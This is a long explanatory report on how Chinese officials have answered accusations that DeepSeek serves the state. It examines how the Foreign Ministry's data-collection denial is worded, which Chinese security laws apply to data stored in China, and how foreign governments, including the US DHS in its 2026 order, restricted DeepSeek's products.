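# Beijing's official responses to claims that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs serve the state

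## What DeepSeek is accused of, and who answers for Beijing

DeepSeek is a private artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, who also heads the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023 and still runs it. It builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few people outside the industry had heard of it before 20 January 2025, when it released its R1 model, which seemed to match American rivals while using far less computing power. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of value in stock market history, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

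Several governments restricted DeepSeek's products that winter, and US officials have since accused it and other Chinese laboratories of working in various ways for the Chinese state. Beijing has replied many times, often in the same few phrases. How much weight those replies deserve depends on exactly what the accusers allege and on what kind of statement an official denial is.

### The hosted service and the open weights

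People use DeepSeek's models in two ways, and the difference matters for any claim about user data. The first is through the hosted service, which includes DeepSeek's app, its website and its programming interface for software developers. Whatever users type there goes to the company's servers. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It also reserves the right to share that data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities when it believes in good faith that it needs to.

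The other way is to download the model. DeepSeek publishes its "weights", the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can run such open-weight models outside the developer's app or interface and keep control of their own data. R1's licence allows broad use, modification and redistribution, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon offered the model on their own cloud services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors it had set up for the purpose, so it did not need DeepSeek's servers (CAISI, 2026).

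Chinese state media make the same distinction. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) pointed out that a DeepSeek model running locally needs no internet connection and cannot pass private data to third parties. This is correct, but it does not answer the accusations about user data, which concern the hosted service, including the app. People may also use the hosted service without seeing DeepSeek's name, because other firms build products on its programming interface and DeepSeek leaves it to those firms to tell their customers how they handle personal data.

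### Four things that "serving the state" can mean

Accusers tend to treat several charges as one. A company might serve the Chinese state by handing over what its users type, by helping the armed forces or the intelligence services, by censoring its answers as Chinese law requires, or by taking American technology for national ends. Any one of these could be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

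The strongest version of the charge about data is in an April 2025 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities around Chinese AI*, the committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data". It based this partly on technical links between the app and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms carrier that Washington has designated a Chinese military company. But the committee conceded that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed". It described how data could reach the Chinese state, which is a reason for caution, but did not document that the state had received any.

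In June 2025 a senior US official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, alleged that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. This is separate from the question of user data, because a company could give such aid without passing on users' conversations. Military use of DeepSeek's models would not by itself show that the company had helped, since anyone, including an army, can download models with open weights.

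Censorship is the easiest of the four to check, since anyone can put questions to the model. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. The underlying rates are lower than that ratio might suggest. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model followed such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI is hardly neutral, and the US commerce secretary used the release to declare that "American AI dominates". But the models' weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

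The censorship appears to be built into the model's weights, so running DeepSeek on one's own computer protects the user's data but does not remove the slant. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, it found rates of censorship similar to DeepSeek's in Chinese, though relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. That pattern fits a legal duty on the whole Chinese industry better than a special arrangement between one company and the state.

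The remaining charge is that Chinese companies copy American models, chiefly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These accusations are often vague about the state's role. In September 2026 US officials accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Business Today's *China Dismisses Claims Chinese AI Firms “Copying” US Technology* (2026). That falls well short of saying that the government ordered the copying. A company has its own commercial reasons to copy a better product, and a government may know about it and do nothing.

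Denying one charge does not answer the others. Even if Beijing has never asked a company to collect data illegally, as the Foreign Ministry maintains, the army might still be using DeepSeek's models, and the chatbot would still give the official line on Taiwan. Rejecting the copying charge also does not address what happens to the chat logs.

### Who speaks, and what a transcript can show

DeepSeek has often left it to others to respond. In February 2025, when South Korean ministries and companies were discouraging or restricting use of its model, Kim (2025) noted in *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* that the company had not yet commented on the controversy.

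Three official bodies give most of the responses. The main one is the Foreign Ministry, whose spokespeople (Guo Jiakun and Mao Ning, in most of the exchanges about AI) take reporters' questions at a regular briefing in Beijing. The Defence Ministry holds its own news conferences, where its spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, dismissed the claim of military help in June 2025 as "slander and smear". *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, called his response a brief rebuttal. The Chinese embassy in Washington sends written statements to news organisations that ask for comment, so readers often see only the sentences that the outlet chose to print. Other bodies respond when a claim concerns their work. The Commerce Ministry, for example, answered the copying charge in a press release, available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce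 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

On Friday 24 April 2026, a day after the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI technology, Guo told reporters in Beijing that the claims were "entirely baseless", The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported. The embassy in Washington told Reuters the same day that the allegations were "groundless", according to the agency's reporter Raphael Satter. The embassy is part of the Foreign Ministry, so its denial is not independent support for Guo's.

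Most of the exact wording of Beijing's responses comes from Foreign Ministry briefings. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) records a typical session. Guo opened with the foreign minister's travel plans, then took questions from Chinese state media and foreign agencies on subjects from steel tariffs to the Cook Islands. The published version includes 13 questions. The ministry posted an English transcript on its website later that day.

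That transcript is edited. Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021), in *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, collected almost 23,000 question-and-answer pairs from these briefings between 2002 and 2020. They found that reporters are generally free to ask what they like, but the ministry alone decides which exchanges to publish and may omit or adjust passages. The best-known example dates from 2012, when China expelled Al Jazeera correspondent Melissa Chan. Reporters raised the expulsion in 14 of the 18 questions at one briefing. The official transcript included only the other four, with no sign that anything was missing, according to AP's *China ignores questions on expelled journalist*.

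The ministry's English translations also call for some care. Bell (2022) warns in *'Translators and traitors'* that they vary in quality and may convey a different message from the Chinese originals, at times perhaps on purpose.

So a reporter may have asked about DeepSeek even if the question does not appear in the ministry's transcript. Mochtak and Turcsanyi argue that the editing makes the transcripts more useful as a guide to policy, because they contain what the Chinese state wants the world to hear. They treat the transcripts as highly authoritative on that point, but say they should not be read as evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe or intend.

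These statements also do not report the results of an investigation. On 10 February 2025, Guo referred reporters to the "competent authorities" three times, once on DeepSeek and twice on tariffs. More tellingly, when Bloomberg asked about a Wall Street Journal story that Beijing was compiling a list of American technology firms to target with antitrust probes, he said he was not familiar with the matter. He then said that China opposes overstretching the concept of national security, the same stock phrase he had used about DeepSeek a few minutes earlier. He had a position ready without knowing the facts. A spokesperson's denial may be sincere, and even correct, without anyone having looked into what a company in Hangzhou does with its servers. When Guo called the American copying claims baseless in April 2026, he had had less than a day to consider them, and he mentioned no inquiry in the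 remarks that The Peninsula quoted.

### Official praise, and the question of control

Chinese officials have praised DeepSeek as well as defended it. On 10 February 2025, Guo answered a friendly question from China Daily, which asked about the model's outstanding performance and low cost and did not mention the bans. He said China supports "entrepreneurial innovation by Chinese companies" and closed with a pun on the company's name, inviting other countries to join China in "seeking deep" in AI. Later that month, Beijing praised DeepSeek as a success that complements American AI firms rather than competing with them, according to Business Insider's *Beijing says DeepSeek isn't meant to compete against US AI giants* (2025). In March, Lou Qinjian, the spokesman for China's parliament, called the work of DeepSeek's young team "commendable", according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek highlights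 China’s rise in AI, Lou Qinjian says*.

Liang's most conspicuous honour was a seat at a symposium of private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025, where Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, gave a speech. It was the first symposium at that level since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Six business leaders spoke, including the heads of Huawei and the carmaker BYD. Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* does not list Liang among the speakers.

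RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, took his presence as a sign that the government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. That seems a fair reading of the government's priorities, but it reveals little about who makes decisions inside DeepSeek. Jack Ma's attendance is a reason not to read more into the invitation. Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had largely disappeared from public view after the planned stock market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba spin-off, fell through in November 2020. An invitation shows that the leadership approves of a businessman at that moment, and Ma's case shows that approval can lapse. A founder who knows this has a reason to be accommodating, even without an order. The praise does show that Beijing has a stake in DeepSeek's reputation and is not impartial when it defends the company.

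Ownership is better evidence on control, and for most of DeepSeek's history it has pointed to Liang. The House Select Committee, which had a strong incentive to find state control, concluded that DeepSeek and High-Flyer form "an integrated ecosystem under Liang's control", backed by at least $420 million of the fund's money. The committee had weaker evidence of state links, citing DeepSeek's place in a government-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and ties to state-linked hardware organisations. When DeepSeek first took outside investment, in June 2026, Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Many had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead it.

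State investors supplied about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its second round, up from 2 percent in the first. These figures come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites registration records showing that the investment vehicle for the second round holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. If stakes in the vehicle are proportional to the money invested, the state investors in that round together own a little under 5 percent of the company, far too little to outvote the founder.

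But in the first round, every outside investor except the national government's AI fund had to give up its voting rights and lock in its shares for five years. One of the largest investors in the second round was China Mobile, the carrier whose links to DeepSeek's app had alarmed the House Select Committee the year before.

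## The denial that companies are asked to collect data illegally

Many of the early restrictions on DeepSeek rested on fear of what the Chinese state might do with the user data that DeepSeek's hosted service keeps in China. Beijing's answer is a single sentence, given at the Foreign Ministry briefing on 6 February 2025. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, asked about government departments in Seoul that had blocked DeepSeek, and about similar steps in Italy, Australia, India, the United States and Japan. Guo Jiakun replied, "We have never asked and will never ask any company or individual to collect ..."

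In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, this statement comes between an assurance that China protects data privacy by law and a complaint about overstretching national security. Guo did not mention DeepSeek's servers, its privacy policy or any particular statute. The Indian news site Rediff, in *China vows to protect its firms after India, others ban DeepSeek* (2025), said he was referring to worries about the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Although this was Rediff's own interpretation, it identified the right issue, because the fear was more that Chinese law would let Beijing have the data than that Beijing would order DeepSeek to break the law.

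### A sentence older than DeepSeek

Guo omitted the data statement on 17 February, when AFP asked him about South Korea's decision to suspend downloads of the app. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" for specifics and said that Beijing asks Chinese companies to "strictly abide by local laws and regulations" overseas. This answer does little to defend DeepSeek, because if the app broke South Korean law, it did so against Beijing's stated expectations.

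By 24 April the South Korean regulator had found a breach, and Reuters asked for comment. Guo said he was "not familiar with the exact situation" and returned to the data statement, this time denying that China asks anyone to illegally collect or store data "for the Chinese government". The extra phrase appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2025* (2025) but not in Global Times' account of the same answer, published that day, so a translator may have added it. Either way, the denial did not address the regulator's accusation, which was that DeepSeek had transferred users' data without consent, not that Beijing had asked it to.

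A week earlier another spokesman, Lin Jian, had given the same denial when Bloomberg asked about the British government's concern that companies in Britain were photographing important infrastructure with Chinese-made drones. His reply, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025* (2025), differs from Guo's February wording only in small ways, such as leaving out "or individual".

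This denial grew out of the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that Washington wanted its allies to keep out of their networks. The foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that Chinese law gives no institution the power to make companies build "mandatory back doors", according to Techsauce's *Remarks by Chinese Foreign Ministry Spokesperson, Mr. Lu Kang over Huawei issue*. In February 2019 the US vice-president, Mike Pence, told the Munich Security Conference that Chinese law obliged companies such as Huawei to open their data to the security apparatus. Geng Shuang, then a ministry spokesman, responded by denying that China asks companies to "collect or provide" data held in other countries "by installing 'backdoors' or by violating local laws", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on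 February 18, 2019* (2019).

The following month, a reporter asked Li Keqiang, then China's premier, whether Beijing told Chinese companies to spy on foreign countries. He answered without the earlier legal qualifications: "We did not do that and will not do that in the future," as quoted in PBS's *China's premier denies Beijing tells tech companies to spy*. This was the broadest denial of the series, and Guo's 2025 answers did not repeat it.

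When the short video app TikTok came under pressure, the ministry kept Geng's wording but cut the reference to backdoors. Mao Ning used this version the day after TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress, four months before Liang founded DeepSeek (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 24, 2023*, 2023). She used it again in January 2025 when asked about Elon Musk's comments on TikTok, according to MLex's *China denies data collection amid Musk's TikTok concerns* (2025). Just over two weeks later, Guo used different wording in the denial about DeepSeek.

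| Date | Subject | What Beijing says it never asks companies to do | Location of the data | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Huawei | collect or provide data | other countries | local laws |
| March 2023 | TikTok | collect or provide data | abroad | local laws |
| January 2025 | TikTok | collect or provide data | foreign countries | local laws |
| 6 February 2025 | DeepSeek | collect or store data | not stated | laws |
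| 17 April 2025 | Drones in Britain | collect or store data | not stated | laws |
| 24 April 2025 | DeepSeek | collect or store data for the Chinese government | not stated | laws |

### What the wording covers

The 2025 sentence is broader than the Huawei and TikTok replies in that it is not limited to data held outside China. Those replies would not have covered DeepSeek's servers, which are in China. But the 2025 sentence omits the word "provide," and handing data over is exactly what DeepSeek's critics worry about.

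A denial limited to "collect or store" leaves out other things a company might do with data. Article 3 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's English version, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), lists use, processing, transmission, provision and disclosure as activities separate from collection and storage. Nobody outside the ministry knows why the wording changed. The officials who drafted it may have had in mind an app that critics accused of gathering too much data, and the drone answer suggests that the new wording soon became standard.

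The wording has also changed from "local laws" to "laws." "Local laws" plainly meant those of the country where the company did business. "Laws" alone could mean Chinese law, and the denial would then mean very little, because Beijing would be denying only that it asks companies to break rules it writes itself. A charitable reader could infer that Beijing still means local laws, since Guo said on 17 February that Chinese companies should obey them. But Guo was instructing companies, whereas Geng's 2019 promise was about the government's own requests.

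The word "asked" matters less, because English versions of the February sentence differ. Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025) uses "never demanded, nor will it require". CGTN's *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025) uses "encourage", which would rule out a hint as well as an order. State media treat the verbs as interchangeable, so the difference between a request and a requirement is a weak basis for an argument. None of these translations, though, covers a company that volunteers its data or an agency that takes data without asking.

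### What Chinese law requires

Most of the attention has gone to the National Intelligence Law. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation used in Murray Scot Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). They must also keep secret what they know of that work. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies acting lawfully "may require" such help, in China Justice Observer's translation (2020). Chinese officials cite Article 8 in reply. According to China Daily, Geng summarised it in February 2019 as requiring intelligence agencies to obey the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of people and organisations.

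Two other laws fit DeepSeek's case more closely because they deal with data and networks. Under article 35 of the Data Security Law, police and state security agencies that need data to protect national security or investigate crimes must go through "strict approval procedures", and the organisations concerned "shall cooperate". The article does not mention a court. Under article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.

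Similarly, article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" in their lawful work on national security and crime, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since 1 January 2026. Older commentary calls this article 28, because the amendment raised many article numbers by two. For example, the rule that operators of critical infrastructure must keep certain data in China is article 37 in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* and article 39 in the current text.

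The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) has warned American firms that Chinese security laws give Beijing "expanded legal grounds for accessing and controlling data" that they hold in China. The agency has its own reasons to issue such warnings, but the text of article 35 supports this one.

### Can a company refuse?

Lawyers have argued for years about how far the National Intelligence Law reaches, mostly with Huawei in mind. Tanner reads it broadly. He argues that earlier security laws obliged people to help stop foreign spies, whereas this one obliges them to help Chinese intelligence gather information, a shift from "defense" to "offense". The law does not define intelligence work, and it ties that work to Xi's "comprehensive concept of national security", which can include economics, technology and culture. It does not expressly allow anyone to refuse, and it punishes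 people who "obstruct" intelligence work without explaining how obstruction differs from failing to help.

Tanner also notes that the drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, which helps Beijing's case. He doubts that the change protects companies much, because "organizations" stayed on the list and officials can approach employees as individual citizens.

Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, accepts that article 7 creates an obligation but argues that intelligence work under it "must be defensive in nature", as quoted by The Diplomat (2019). The magazine replied that this concedes the main point, since citizens must still help and only the timing is in dispute. Gu's limit would also give foreign users of DeepSeek little protection, because an agency that suspects a foreigner of plotting against China can call its interest in that person's chats defensive.

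Huawei commissioned the most detailed case for a narrow reading of Chinese law. In May 2018 its Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, argued that the law does not compel the company to plant backdoors. When the Financial Times examined the question in 2019, Zhong Lun added that the intelligence law does not oblige Huawei to carry out "malicious activities", which would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. Lester Ross, a Beijing partner at the American firm WilmerHale, called this argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work.

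Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, examined Zhong Lun's submission at length in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019) and did not find it convincing. He acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei's position, so American scholars were themselves divided.

Huawei also hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review Zhong Lun's work. The review broadly agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, which reported on Clarke's opinion. But *Lawfare by proxy*, by Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies China, says the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also noticed that a Huawei document in Poland cited a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's denial as legal support, calling it a "Chinese government clarification" of the law, although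 a spokesperson's remarks do not bind Chinese courts or security agencies.

Part of the argument is about penalties, since a company might be able to refuse without consequence if the intelligence law does not punish a plain refusal. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws* cites rules issued in November 2017 under a related law, the Counter-Espionage Law, which treat refusing to give legally required assistance as an intention to obstruct. Because the rules govern counter-espionage, they do not settle what "obstruct" means in the intelligence law, but they show how the authorities have read similar words.

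Geng also argued in 2019 that many countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, oblige companies to help their intelligence services. Such duties do exist elsewhere, but Tanner sees a difference in what a company can do about a demand it considers improper. American firms have challenged intelligence requests in federal court, while the Chinese law sets out no procedure for suspending a demand or suing over it. A company can complain, though perhaps only to the agency that made the demand.

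Much of this dispute matters little for DeepSeek, because it stores its users' data in China. The narrow reading of the intelligence law is most persuasive on whether Beijing can make a company sabotage equipment in another country, but the Financial Times judged that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China. Article 35 of the Data Security Law applies there whichever side is right about the intelligence law.

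### A prompt from Seoul

Suppose a woman in Seoul opens the DeepSeek app and asks for help with a letter about her employer, a shipbuilder. The app sends her prompt to a server in China, though no official has asked for it. The company collects the prompt to produce an answer and stores it under its own privacy policy. The Data Security Law now applies, since it governs data handling in mainland China and makes no exception for foreigners' data.

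Some weeks later, a state security agency takes an interest in the shipbuilder. Its officers get approval under article 35 and ask DeepSeek for the woman's chats. The company must cooperate, and must also keep any secrets involved if the request counts as intelligence work. It hands over the chats, and the woman never finds out.

The data statement would still be true because the agency asked DeepSeek to provide data, not to collect or store it, and the request followed Chinese law. Geng's 2019 wording included "provide", but it would also still be true because the chats were in China, not in another country. Li's denial would be harder to defend if the agency wanted the shipbuilder's secrets, although he could say that nobody had told DeepSeek to spy, only to open its files.

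Guo's statement would be false on any reading if the agency instead told DeepSeek to record something that Chinese law forbids it to record. If the recording was legal in China but illegal in South Korea, whether the statement was true would depend on whose laws he meant.

South Korean police who wanted the same chats would be in a weaker position, because Article 36 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval. Companies that do so face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases. The maximum fine for refusing China's own security agencies is 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate. A company of DeepSeek's size could easily pay that, so the fine is unlikely to deter it from refusing, and Liang has far more to lose from falling out with the authorities.

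### What investigators have found

The Seoul example is hypothetical, and none of the main findings about DeepSeek's data documents a similar case. The closest is the company's own privacy policy, which allows it to share data with public authorities, as many technology companies' policies do. Together with article 35, the policy gives agencies a lawful way to obtain the data, but it does not show that any agency has done so.

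South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, halted new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025. It said the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might be collecting too much personal information, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. It was then unclear whether the third party was the Chinese government. DeepSeek's website stayed accessible during the halt.

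The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had transferred users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent while the app was available in South Korea's app stores. It had also sent the text of their prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek told the commission that it had sent the prompts to improve the service and had stopped on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted and establish a proper legal basis for its overseas transfers. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April.

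This was a breach by the company, and the commission did not find that the Chinese government had received the data. The transfers did give prompts to another Chinese company with the same duty to cooperate under article 35, so the security agencies had one more company they could ask for them. DeepSeek's response fitted the finding better than the ministry's did. The company had already changed the practice at issue by the time Guo told Reuters that he was not familiar with the situation and objected to overstretching national security.

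Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, reported in February 2025 that the login page of DeepSeek's website contained heavily disguised code that could send some users' login information to China Mobile, the state-owned carrier. Researchers who tested logins from North America saw no data go there, though they could not rule it out for other users. If the code did send data, a state-owned company would have received it without any agency having to ask.

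## The argument that the bans overstretch national security

In the data statement, Beijing denies a particular practice. In its other stock reply, it accuses foreign governments of overstretching national security, saying they restrict DeepSeek because it is Chinese and use security as cover for a trade fight. Whether that is fair depends partly on the restriction, because governments have imposed quite different ones.

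### What governments have restricted

A privacy regulator that suspects a breach of data protection law can restrict a service for everyone in the country, usually until the company fixes the problem. Banning a service from official devices affects only people who work for the government or use its equipment. A government could also ban DeepSeek for the general public on security grounds, but none of the measures below does that.

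| Date | Where | What the measure restricts | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers to the privacy regulator |
| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Use by government bodies | A Chinese product that may leak data across the border |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Government devices and systems | Security risk |
| February 2025 | South Korea | Government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
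| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | State devices and networks | Possible access by Beijing, and security flaws |
| March 2025 | US Commerce Department | Staff devices | No published order |
| 27 June 2025 | Germany | Berlin's privacy regulator asks Apple and Google to consider blocking the app | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
| 9 July 2025 | Czech Republic | Use in state administration | Possible access to data under Chinese law |
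| 24 July 2026 | US federal civilian agencies | Buying or keeping DeepSeek products, including those other firms build with its models | Servers in China, Chinese law, possible flaws |

The Italian regulator had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator called this wholly insufficient and issued its order, which did not concern spying.

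Device bans can extend beyond government devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state executive order that also stops anyone from using DeepSeek over state wireless networks, which would include visitors on personal phones. The Commerce Department's ban is harder to assess because it became known through a Reuters report citing unnamed sources, as CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025) noted.

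### The American order of July 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the broadest US measure. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public only on 19 October, a day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) traces the act to a 2017 directive barring agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The act set up an interagency council to review public and non-public information about a supplier and recommend whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence decide for their own parts of the government. A supplier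 has limited recourse once an order is issued, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

A US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove what they already have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). This goes beyond the ban on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek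 products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public learned of the order.

DHS's case starts from the location of DeepSeek's servers and the power Chinese law gives the authorities to access private companies' infrastructure. It does not depend on state ownership, since DHS describes DeepSeek as "privately-owned". Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, misreported the legal power as one to access American government infrastructure, which would be a far more serious charge.

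DHS presents most of the threats it lists as possibilities. It says that prompts from government users "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China, that this data "could produce actionable intelligence", and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". DHS is more definite about DeepSeek's iPhone app, citing outside research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in it. Bot Mutiny reports that the footnotes include an analysis by NowSecure, an American mobile security company, along with DeepSeek's own privacy policy and a House select committee report.

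### Two sentences from Mao Ning

On 10 March 2025, AFP asked China's Foreign Ministry about a report that US President Donald Trump was considering restrictions on DeepSeek, including banning it from government equipment. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 10, 2025* (2025) gives Mao's full answer: "We oppose overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and tech issues ..."

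Eight days later Reuters asked about the Commerce Department's ban, which was already in force, while the earlier measure had been under consideration. Mao gave the same two sentences, except that "We oppose" became "China opposes" and "companies" became "enterprises", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025* (2025).

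On 20 October 2026, Mao made the same argument in slightly different English. She said China "consistently opposes the overstretching of the concept of national security" and the politicising of science, technology, economic and trade issues, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News. She also promised to "resolutely safeguard" Chinese companies' rights. The state news agency Xinhua reported the same two points in *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), published by People's Daily Online.

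Neither of the March 2025 answers contains the data statement, and neither AP nor Xinhua reported it in October 2026. Guo Jiakun had used both the overstretch argument and the data statement in February 2025, and Mao may have thought that his denial still stood. But DHS had based its order largely on Chinese agencies' legal access to data, and the replies that AP and Xinhua reported do not mention that access.

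A Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "discriminatory restrictive measures" on the pretext of national security and of "abusing administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises" (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, Global Times). The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that cause China substantive harm, but did not specify what those measures would be.

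Beijing's argument has two premises, that governments ban DeepSeek because of its nationality rather than its conduct, and that security is a pretext. Beijing concludes that the bans politicise trade. The premises need separate tests, since a government could single out Chinese companies because it honestly fears spying, or use a real flaw in an app to help its own industry.

### Nationality or conduct?

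Beijing has some good evidence for the first premise. Taiwan's digital ministry said it banned DeepSeek partly because it is a Chinese product. According to Inside Global Tech, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 to keep DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" off state devices. Such a rule would apply even to a Chinese model that nobody had tested.

Other governments did point to conduct that could lead to findings against a company of any nationality. Virginia's governor cited studies that had found several security flaws in DeepSeek, including unencrypted data transmission, as well as possible access by Beijing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. South Korea's regulator found that the company had transferred data without consent. Berlin's privacy commissioner said DeepSeek had not shown that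 German users' data received protection in China equivalent to the European Union's.

American companies have faced similar measures. The Italian regulator that acted against DeepSeek had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also on privacy grounds. India told finance ministry staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 for fear of leaks. These cases show that officials worry about confidential text going to any outside AI service, though most of the restrictions on DeepSeek name it alone.

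The American supply chain law has also reached beyond China. The first published order under it, in September 2025, removed Acronis products from the intelligence agencies. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes Acronis as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. The case is an imperfect counterexample, because the company's founder was born in the Soviet Union and suspicion of Russia may have played a part.

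Many of the device bans rest on DeepSeek being subject to Chinese law, rather than on its nationality or its conduct in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek can fix an app that leaks data, but it cannot exempt itself from the duty to cooperate with Chinese security agencies. Beijing could reasonably reply that this argument condemns every company in China for laws those companies did not write. Still, DeepSeek chose to keep foreign users' data in China, and that choice is part of its conduct.

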